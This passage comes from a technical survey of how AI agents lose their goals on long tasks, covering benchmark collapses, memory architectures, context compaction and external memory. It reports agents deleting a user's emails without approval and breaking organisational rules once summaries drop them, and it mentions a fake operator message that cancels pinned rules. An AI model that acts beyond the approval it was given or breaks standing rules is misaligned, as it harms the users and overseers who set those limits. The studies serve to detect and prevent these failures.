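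An agent's misreading of its situation explains the collapses better than a lack of space in its context window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. The window was also far smaller than the 100,000 tokens or more that these models can read. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse than those with smaller ones, which fits the running-sum experiment, where a short history also helped.

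### The current version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, with 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run. A chart from AI Engineer (2026), which organised a conference where Andon Labs spoke, shows about 2,000 turns per run, compared with about 75 in typical tests of programming agents. The new version is also harsher, because suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries may be late, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. However, agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

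Andon Labs reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, compared with $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, whereas every model's activity dropped markedly after about 120 days in the original test. The leading models have thus largely overcome the collapse that the benchmark was built to expose.

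The remaining differences in score are weaker evidence about coherence. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, but much of the gap between the agents and that figure may come from business skill. Andon Labs credits the leaders with finding good prices as well as with consistency. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. An agent can do all of this without losing track of its goal. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer business simulation, scores separate aspects of an agent's performance because final outcomes reveal little about why agents fail.

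### Detecting a meltdown

Khanal and colleagues tried to detect derailment automatically, from the pattern of an agent's tool use. At each step, their method takes the last five tool calls and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over different tools:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. Entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all five calls go to the same tool, to 2.32 bits, when each goes to a different one. The method records a "meltdown" at the first step where the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. The rationale is that an agent that has lost its way jumps between tools without a clear strategy.

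By this measure, stronger models melted down more often. On the longest tasks, the method flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, the two models with the highest partial-credit scores on those tasks. No other model exceeded 4%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to strong models attempting ambitious, complicated strategies that sometimes get out of control, while weak models follow simple routines that never finish the task.

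The formula suggests that stronger models may have scored higher simply because they used a wider range of tools. With five calls, the entropy can exceed 1.711 bits only if the agent uses at least four different tools. An agent that reads five files in a row, then lists a folder, reads another file, edits it and runs the tests would soon count as melting down, though it is working normally. The measure would miss an agent that calls one tool over and over, so it would probably have missed Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily threats. o3-mini's 1,300 messages contained no valid tool calls to measure. The harness also stopped any run that made an identical call three times within six steps, which cut short the most obvious loops.

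Khanal and colleagues propose that a harness could respond to a meltdown by saving the agent's progress and restarting the agent with a fresh context. They did not test this. The proposal fits the finding that removing old history helps, but it would need a detector that also recognises repetition.

### Rising error rates and declining hazard

In the running-sum experiment, models make more errors as a run goes on. In Ord's later analysis of METR's data, however, the hazard rate declines over the course of a task. The two findings are compatible, partly because turn accuracy averages over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, whereas a hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed.

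If a single wrong total counts as failure, a run that has not yet failed has no errors in its history. Self-conditioning therefore cannot affect when the first mistake occurs or explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns. It matters when an agent can make a mistake and still succeed. For example, the vending business could easily have survived one failed restocking, but it could not survive the agent's reaction to that failure.

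In tasks like these, self-conditioning should raise the hazard over time, as more runs accumulate unrepaired errors. A suite of varied tasks can hide this rise. The earlier suite had hard and easy tasks, with success rates of 25% and 75% at two hours. If the hazard rises within each kind, with a Weibull shape of 1.2, success on eight-hour tasks falls to under 0.1% for the hard kind and about 22% for the easy kind, an average of 11%. A constant hazard across the whole suite would give 6%. The suite would therefore appear to have a declining hazard, with a shape of about 0.84, even though the agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works on any one task.

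METR's data hint that self-conditioning is not the main influence on its results. If it were, the hazard should decline more steeply in reasoning models than in earlier ones, since the Qwen3 reasoning models were immune to self-conditioning. Ord found that the shape of the hazard curve changed little as models improved. This is weak evidence, because the estimates are noisy and immunity on a running-sum task may not extend to an agent that must build on its own earlier work.

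## Memory inside the model: attention, recurrent state and weights

By an agent's two-hundredth step, its prompt may contain the user's instructions, a long record of work and a failing test. The network has to use the relevant parts of that text to choose its next action. It can keep a record of every token, compress the text into a state of fixed size, or change its own weights as it reads. Most tests of these mechanisms measure whether the network can recall a fact, which is only part of pursuing a goal.

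### The attention cache

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, every token produces a key, which serves as a label, a value, which holds the information to pass on, and a query, which specifies what to look up. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values so far:

oₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

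The product q·k is large when a query matches a key, so a token with a strong match gets most of the weight in the average, however far back it is.

To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the model keeps them in a store called the KV cache. Consider a model with 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) of width 128, which stores each number in 2 bytes. One token then takes up:

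2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

The model stores keys and values for each token. These take about 0.25 MB per token, so a million tokens need 246 GB of memory. The model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the context.

Developers have sharply reduced the size of this cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models whose cache at a million tokens is about 2% as large as that of a common design with 8 heads of width 128. For the model above, 2% would be about 5 GB. DeepSeek's models merge the entries of neighbouring tokens into weighted averages. Some layers merge small groups and use only the most relevant entries, while others merge much larger groups and use them all. The models also keep the entries of the most recent tokens unmerged.

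*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that shares cache entries between layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. Its main cache needs 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a million tokens. Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises its computation per new token by only a quarter. Such models keep a distant token only as part of an average, so attention no longer preserves everything exactly.

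A cache that uses less memory allows more steps before the harness has to shorten the history, but that alone doesn't show the agent will pursue its goal for longer. The newer DeepSeek model does better on agent benchmarks than its predecessor, but it is also larger and was trained differently. Even with a million-token model available, DeepSeek used a "discard-all" strategy that clears the accumulated tool history when the context gets too long on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark.

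### Uneven use of long contexts

A model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. Suppose one relevant token has a match score that exceeds each of the scores of n irrelevant tokens by a. Its weight in the average is eᵃ / (eᵃ + n). With a thousand irrelevant tokens, a margin of 6.9 gives the relevant token half the weight. With a million, the same margin gives it 0.1%, and half the weight requires a margin of 13.8. Training can teach a network to make sharper matches, so this difficulty is not a fixed limit.

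Models with the same advertised context window have differed greatly in how well they retrieve information from it. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, and the model must give the answer to a particular one. On a version with eight such requests, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on contexts between 512,000 and a million tokens. In September, the programmer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% in that range on OpenAI's eight-request test, and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000.

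DeepSeek also compared several models at a million tokens, using MRCR and CorpusQA. It considers CorpusQA, a question-answering test, closer to real use. Its MRCR scores are not comparable with those above because the set-up differs.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

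DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored nearly twice as high with reasoning as without it, though its context contained the same text in both cases. Much of the failure without reasoning must therefore have come from how the model used the text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) offers a similar interpretation of long-context failures, in which the model has the evidence in its window but often loses it during processing, before it can influence the next token.

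The wording of the prompt also affects recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, gave small models documents in which they had changed the answer to a trivia question. When they asked the original question, a model with ordinary attention gave the changed answer in 16.4% of cases. When they ended the prompt with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, it did so in 73.8%. Much larger models probably depend less on exact wording.

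This matters for goals because a retrieval test always includes a question about the hidden item, whereas an agent often has to recall an instruction without being prompted for it. In the library migration, a failing test shares few words with the team's rule against changing the public interface, so it gives the model little help in finding the rule.

### Compressing the past into a fixed state

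Linear attention avoids the growing cache by removing the exponential from the attention formula. The model can then add each key and value to a single matrix S and discard the originals:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

A linear-attention layer is a recurrent network that updates a state as it reads, and the state stays the same size however long the text is. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), one linear-attention head of width d is equivalent to a recurrent layer with a state of d² + d numbers. At width 128, the d² part is a matrix of 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens.

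The stored items interfere because they share the same matrix. If every key has length 1, looking up key kⱼ returns:

Sᵀkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ) vᵢ, summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the value being retrieved, and the rest is interference from other items whose keys overlap with kⱼ. The interference is certain to disappear only if the keys are all perpendicular to one another. A 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such keys, so a 129th must overlap with at least one of the others.

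The delta rule reduces the problem by first checking what the state already returns for the new key, then writing only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β kₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

With β = 1, looking up kₜ immediately afterwards returns exactly vₜ. This suits a record that changes, because a new value replaces the old one under the same key. But a write still alters the values returned for other keys that overlap with it. Suppose a model stores 10 and then 20 under two keys with an overlap of 0.6. Plain linear attention returns 22 for the first key and 26 for the second. The delta rule returns the correct 20 for the second key, but 18.4 instead of 10 for the first.

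Many recurrent layers also have a forget gate, which shrinks the old state at each token. A factor of 0.999 per token would leave about 0.005% of an item after 10,000 tokens. To preserve an instruction from the start of a long run, the network has to learn to keep this factor extremely close to 1 in the part of the state that stores the instruction.

### How much a fixed state can recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto compared four kinds of linear attention with ordinary attention in models of about 340 million parameters. The models predicted most tokens about equally well. The linear-attention models were worse at completing a rare pair of words that had appeared earlier in the text, especially if it was more than 500 tokens back.

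The gap was larger on copying. After ordinary training, the attention model predicted 95.4% of the tokens in a repeated 2,048-token passage, compared with 56% for DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored close to 50%, about as well as it did without having seen the passage. The attention model dropped to 33% at that length because the passage and its copy were together longer than the window it had been trained on.

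However, ordinary training had left much of DeltaNet's state capacity unused, so lack of space was not its main problem at these lengths. In separate tests, the number of items a linear layer could retrieve grew in proportion to the size of its state, at roughly one item per 32 to 36 stored numbers. A single layer of the size used in the language models learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token text. After training on copying, the DeltaNet language model reproduced 4,096-token passages with 99.8% accuracy. After further training on longer passages, its accuracy was 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768. Even then, it remained far from exact recall over a million tokens.

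*What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that a head with a 128 × 128 state can hold about 128 associations, the number of mutually perpendicular keys that fit in 128 dimensions. Lindqvist and Orvieto's ratio implies a higher capacity, roughly 450, probably because their test only requires the model to pick out the right token, which it can do despite some interference.

### Hybrids and the difference between recall and control

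Hybrid models combine the two mechanisms, often with three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer. In the 60-layer example, this ratio would cut the growing cache from 246 GB to about 61 GB at a million tokens, while the recurrent layers would add only about 12 MB.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this design at 7 billion parameters in *Olmo Hybrid*. Their baseline, Olmo 3, had full attention in a quarter of its layers and attention to only the last 4,096 tokens in the rest. In the hybrid, they replaced the limited-attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a forget gate. On RULER, a long-context test, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0. Olmo 3 scored slightly higher at 4,000 tokens. These results again mainly concern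 finding and using information in a text.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing how a network holds an instruction. They gave two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, a context to read, then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question.

With only the attention cache, the models kept 64–98% of their usual accuracy at retrieving items from a list or a small dictionary, but with only the recurrent state they retrieved nothing correctly. When the context contained an instruction to answer only in a certain language, the models with only the recurrent state kept 70–80% of their usual compliance, while those with only the cache complied about 1% of the time. A model with only the cache could correctly name French as the required language and still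 answer in English.

Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in an unnatural condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the context that supplied the cache, and the language came from the context that supplied the recurrent state. But the two parts still depend on each other. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that a hybrid's linear-attention layers build the query that its attention layers use to search the text.

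An agent can fail in the same way if it can still access the text of its goal but no longer follows it. Asking the agent to repeat its instructions would not reveal this failure. Afendulev and colleagues used small models and simple instructions about language and persona, so their experiment does not show whether a recurrent state would preserve a rule about a programming interface through 100,000 tokens of tool output, or whether hybrids pursue goals for longer than transformers.

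### Changing the weights during use

In test-time training, a model continues to learn from the text it is reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the idea with a network that predicts each token, measures its error ℓ, and adjusts its weights W by gradient descent:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The text then influences later output through the changed weights, even if the model can no longer attend to it. The method is closely related to linear attention. If S is a set of weights and the error is ½‖Sᵀk − v‖², one gradient step of size β gives exactly the delta rule. *Select-TTT* (2026) traces such "fast weights", which change while the network is in use, to the early 1990s.

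*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that updating every weight once on a context of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. The update also invalidates the attention cache, because the cached keys and values depend on the weights. The paper's method instead updates only the weights that produce queries, so the cache stays valid.

Other recent methods make the technique easier to add to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates the final matrix in each block that processes tokens individually, once per chunk of tokens instead of after every token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* calculates its update directly from stored activations before the model begins to answer.

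Next-token prediction is a poor guide to what an agent must remember. A 15-token rule that appears once in a 100,000-token record contributes only 0.015% of the predictions that drive the simplest form of the update. The rest mostly teach the model to predict tool output and code. *Select-TTT* makes its updates depend on the query, which could help if the query concerns the rule. These methods aim to make better use of long text, but success at that would not by itself show that an agent keeps to its goal for longer.

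A developer can discard the changed weights after each job, but then nothing carries over to the next. Continual learning aims to keep such changes, at the risk of overwriting what the model already knew. Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiment illustrates this risk, although the training took place before use. As DeltaNet learned to copy, its accuracy at predicting unseen ordinary text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

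Lindqvist and Orvieto avoided most of the damage with a gentler approach. During the last fifth of ordinary training, they repeated some sentences and gave more weight to predictions that benefited from distant context. Their model then matched a normally trained attention model at long-distance recall, and its general prediction worsened only slightly. They could do this because they had ordinary text to mix in, whereas an agent that learns from a single job sees mostly that job.

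### Why long chains of updates need written steps

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time, a thousand times. To work out where the ball ends up, a model must combine all the swaps in order. A transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, but information can pass through only as many rounds of processing as the network has layers.

Merrill and colleagues set out a theoretical limit on fixed-depth transformers, which can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth. Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no fixed-depth transformer can track swaps in sequences of every length in a single pass.

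A model can avoid the limit by writing down the arrangement after each swap. Every token it writes starts another pass through all the layers, so each pass only has to apply one swap to an arrangement already written in the text. Sequential computation therefore grows with the length of the text, even though the network's depth is fixed.

The theorem does not set a maximum length for any particular model. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs and keep pairing the results, finishing a thousand swaps in ten rounds. Because the required depth grows so slowly, a deep network might in principle handle quite long chains. The theorem also does not explain the failures on the running-sum task, since a fixed-depth network can add numbers in parallel. Those failures reflect what the models had learned, not a proven limit of their architecture.

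Some recurrent layers can track swaps without writing them down. In Merrill and colleagues' version of Gated DeltaNet, the delta rule can subtract up to twice the content stored under a key, so it can reverse the content's sign as well as erase it. With a suitable key, this reversal exchanges two entries in the state. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 and similar models lack this feature.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs to test the theory. When a program repeatedly reassigned five variables, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. Without the sign reversal, the recurrent model got only 21% right after 64 updates, about the same as guessing. When the task was to look up one entry in a list of 128 bits, the transformer and the hybrid were nearly perfect, but the recurrent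 model scored only 68%, where guessing would give 50%. When a program required both skills, only the hybrid with sign reversal did well at every length. These tasks were synthetic, and the sign reversal made little difference to how well larger models predicted ordinary text.

An agent writes down its actions and reads the results as it goes, so the limit applies only to what the model must work out within a single pass. In the library migration, the agent might move a function between files ten times. If the context lists only the moves, the model has to combine them each time it needs to find the function. If the agent also notes the function's current location after each move, the model needs only the latest note, provided the harness has kept it in the context.

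## Summarising the past to make room

A note about where a function is now located helps the agent only while it stays in the context, and on a long job the harness eventually has to remove something. Compaction shortens the older text to make room for further steps. It can also improve the model's answers, since models use very long contexts unevenly. However, *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that discarded information is unavailable to the model in later steps. The agent can get it back only if another copy exists, for example in a file.

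### From trigger to resumption

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the procedure for Claude models. When the server counts more than a set number of tokens in the conversation, 150,000 by default, the model writes a summary. The server puts this summary in a marked block, and the model continues its work from there. In later requests, the server drops every message that came before the block.

The default instruction is to write a summary that lets the model continue the task, with anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't list standing rules, but developers can replace it with their own instruction.

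Other harnesses follow similar steps. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that harnesses usually compact when the context window is 90–95% full. Harnesses differ more in what they keep word for word. In OpenCode, the open-source programming harness used in that study, the new context contains only the system message (the developer's text, which the harness sends before the conversation in every call), the summary and an instruction to continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer option that also keeps the last few turns unchanged.

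According to Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code also re-reads up to five files it has worked on, starting with the most recently modified, and reloads the project's main instruction file. Rules that apply only to certain files are summarised with everything else. A rule that the team in the library migration typed into the conversation would be no better protected.

### Truncation, summaries and learned selection

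The simplest alternative to a summary is truncation, which deletes old material without replacing it. A harness may keep only the latest steps, or clear old tool results and keep the rest of the conversation. Neither method needs an extra call to the model.

A third approach trains a system to select what the model will need. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores every tool result outside the prompt and splits it into fragments, such as single records. At each step, a small separate network scores the fragments for relevance and predicts which ones the next action will use. The model then receives the user's request, the latest interaction, the selected fragments and a short progress note that it updates itself. A fragment left out at one step can return later, which happened in 40% of runs. Li and colleagues trained the network on successful runs, which show which earlier information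 later actions used.

The comparison used 168 test tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that uses simulated everyday apps. The summaries came from ACON, a method that tunes the summariser's instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.5 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| Last five steps (truncation) | 42.9 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
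| Summaries (ACON) | 70.2 | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| Learned selection (CarryOn) | 79.8 | 84.5 | 72.0 |

Summaries helped Claude a great deal but made the other two models perform worse. Li and colleagues had tuned the summariser's instructions with Claude, which may explain part of the difference. ACON also did badly in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Peng and Wang, 2026), where GPT-5.6-luna averaged 44.5% across three benchmarks with an ordinary agent loop and 22.7% with ACON.

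Most of CarryOn's advantage for Claude did not come from the trained network. When Li and colleagues replaced the network's choices with the most recent fragments, success fell only from 79.8% to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks. Without the progress note, it fell to 66.1%. The note records finished work, remaining obligations and the next operation, which a system needs to keep track of during a long task.

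### Folding away finished subtasks

An automatic trigger can interrupt the agent in the middle of a piece of work, but folding waits until a subtask is finished. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent two extra tools. One opens a branch for a subtask, and the other closes it with a short message about the outcome. The harness then removes the branch's intermediate steps, keeping only the message. The user's original request stays word for word in the main thread.

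Sun and colleagues tested this on 150 difficult search questions from BrowseComp-Plus, using a model with 36 billion parameters. The folding and summarising agents each had a window of about 32,000 tokens, while a third agent kept its full history in a window ten times as large. Before any special training, the full-history agent scored 47.8%, folding 42.0% and summarising 38.6%. The researchers then trained all three by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After that, folding scored 56.7%, the full-history agent 54.0% and summarising 52.7%.

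The folding agent's score rose to 62.0% when training also penalised it for filling up the main thread or straying outside a subtask. With this training, the main thread averaged about 8,000 tokens, although the agent processed over 100,000 in total. Training made more difference than the choice between folding and summaries, since agents using the two methods scored only four points apart when trained the same way.

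In the migration, the agent could handle each file in its own branch. The main thread would then contain the goal, the rule about the interface and up to sixty short reports. The agent would still have to include in each report anything that later files depend on, such as the new name of a shared internal function.

### Why good scores can hide lost rules

On longer tasks with stronger models, the method of compaction has mattered less. Salle and colleagues tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. None of the four alternatives they tried, including one that saved a full copy of the old context to a file, beat ordinary summaries. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also hardly changed when the compaction threshold rose from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the threshold, scoring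 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The tests covered only a few tasks, with two runs per setting.

Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are unusually forgiving. The objective never changes, and the agent can reread its work from disk after a compaction. It cannot recover a rule this way if the rule exists only in the conversation.

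The program-rebuilding task had three such rules, which banned copying the original program, using the internet, and deriving the new version from the old one. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. If every summary lost a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten. The actual loss was slower, which suggests that a rule tends to stay once a summary has restated it, although the runs that reached ten summaries may differ from the others. In records of real programming sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what not to change about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

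In early 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. It began deleting them anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction.

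*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted some without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those. It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

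Wang and colleagues also placed rules of various kinds in histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summarisers and other compactors they tested kept only 17% of the rules on average, but up to about 90% in some histories of 10,000 tokens. The summaries were about the same length in both cases, so those of the longer histories had to cover ten times as much material in the same space.

### The Governance Decay experiment

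*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) measured how losing a rule changes what an agent does. Each session began with a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the agent received a request it could not fulfil without breaking the rule. The request supplied all the necessary information, so a refusal would reflect the rule rather than a lack of ability. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect.

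Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models, for 189 sessions per condition and 1,323 across all seven conditions. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the rate was 47%. A larger repetition on five of the models found that the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

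The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. These figures come from 405 compacted histories on five models, including some histories that Chen had altered to make losing the rule more likely. A language model judged whether each rule had survived. When three other judges decided by majority vote on 81 sessions, the rates were 0% and 40%.

Chen also edited summaries directly to test whether omitting the rules caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of sessions when its summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary. It also broke no rules with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the history did not cause the failures.

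### Crossing summarisers with agents

GLM-5.1 might have done well in the main test because it acts carefully or because it writes careful summaries. To find out which, Chen had each of three models act on summaries written by itself and by the other two. The table shows the percentage of sessions with a violation, based on 15 sessions per combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
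|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

When GLM wrote the summaries, all three agents rarely broke a rule. When DeepSeek wrote them, GLM broke rules in 53% of sessions, so GLM's good record came mainly from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, which is somewhat too strong. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke rules in 93% of sessions and Claude in only 33%. The summariser still had the larger effect, with average violation rates ranging from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents.

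The summariser's settings also mattered. Chen's main test used tight word limits, which make rules more likely to be lost. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Keeping only the most recent turns led to violations in 38% of sessions, compared with 26% for summaries in the same test. Keeping the oldest turn as well prevented violations entirely, but only because that turn contained the rule, so this method would not protect a rule that a user adds halfway through.

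### Rules that exist only in the context

Five of Chen's nine tasks involved rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write all emails in English. The other four involved general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules but by only 6 for the safety norms. Models learn to refuse many dangerous requests during training, so their weights still contain the norm when the summary omits it. Training doesn't teach them a particular company's spending limit. A safety test of only obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

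The migration's rule against adding an input to a function is vulnerable to being lost in a summary, because adding an input is ordinary programming and only this team has forbidden it. A summary written during a repair can omit the rule and still give the agent everything it needs for its next action.

The same can happen to any information that defines the whole task but doesn't affect the current subtask. An instruction to stop before publishing the new version matters only at the end, so it looks irrelevant each time the history is summarised before then. The agent may work smoothly after each compaction but still complete a different task from the one it was given.

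### Pinning rules and goals

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules separately from the conversation. The harness puts them back word for word after every compaction and checks that they are present. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, violations fell to 0% for all seven models. They also stayed at 0% on three models when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. The agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, so pinning did not make them needlessly cautious.

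A system message gives the same protection if the harness preserves it. When Chen placed rules there, compaction did not increase violations. When the same rules came from elsewhere, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for a user's instruction, 45 for an entry in the agent's memory and 33 for a tool's output. However, only someone who controls the system message can put rules there, and many rules arrive later.

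Pinning requires someone or something to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues automated this with a separate extractor that collects constraints and appends them to the summary, preserving over 90% of them. Chen's method works only for rules that the harness can quote, so it would not help with an expectation the team never stated, such as keeping the library as fast as before.

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had wrongly described the task as deleting promotional emails, which conflicted with the restored instruction. This is a reason to pin the goal as well as the rule. In the migration, the pinned text could be the team's full original request, so that a later summary could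 not redefine the task unnoticed.

The team must also update pinned text when it changes its mind. If it decides in the fourth session to allow one renamed function, the old rule will block legitimate work until someone changes it. Letting the agent treat any later message as an update is also risky. In Chen's tests, a fake operator message cancelling the pinned rules raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that real changes need a separate channel that text in the context cannot imitate.

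## Notes, files and databases outside the context

Pinning works for a few rules because they take up little space, but a long job also produces thousands of decisions, test results and abandoned ideas, too many for any harness to include in every prompt. External memory keeps this material in files, notes or databases outside the context window, and the agent reads back only what it needs. Compaction, by contrast, requires choosing early what to keep, and Anthropic points out in *Scaling Managed Agents* that it is hard to know in advance which parts later steps will need.

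### How an external memory works

The designer must decide what the system writes down, how it organises and finds entries, and when it forgets them. The harness can save every step automatically, which loses nothing but leaves a large store to search. Or the model can write selective notes, which are quicker to read but depend on how well it predicts what later sessions will need. The agent can find entries by reading a fixed file at the start of each session, searching for exact words, or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system can forget an entry by deleting it, overwriting it or ranking it below others.

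An influential early design ranked entries by a simple score. In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) simulated a small town whose 25 characters each kept a record of what they had observed. The harness chose which memories to show the model by adding three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory. A language model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. The harness rescales each of these three scores so that the lowest among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

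Suppose the agent in the library migration used this score when a date-parsing test failed, and its store held three notes. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Note | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A default time zone in the parser broke three tests | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.86 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 2.36 |
| File 41 now uses the new component | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 |
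| Do not change the public interface | 200 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only two of the three notes, the agent does not see the rule, even though it is the most important. The rule's recency score then keeps falling until something retrieves it. Forgetting is reasonable for simulated townspeople, but a standing rule should be in the prompt whatever its score.

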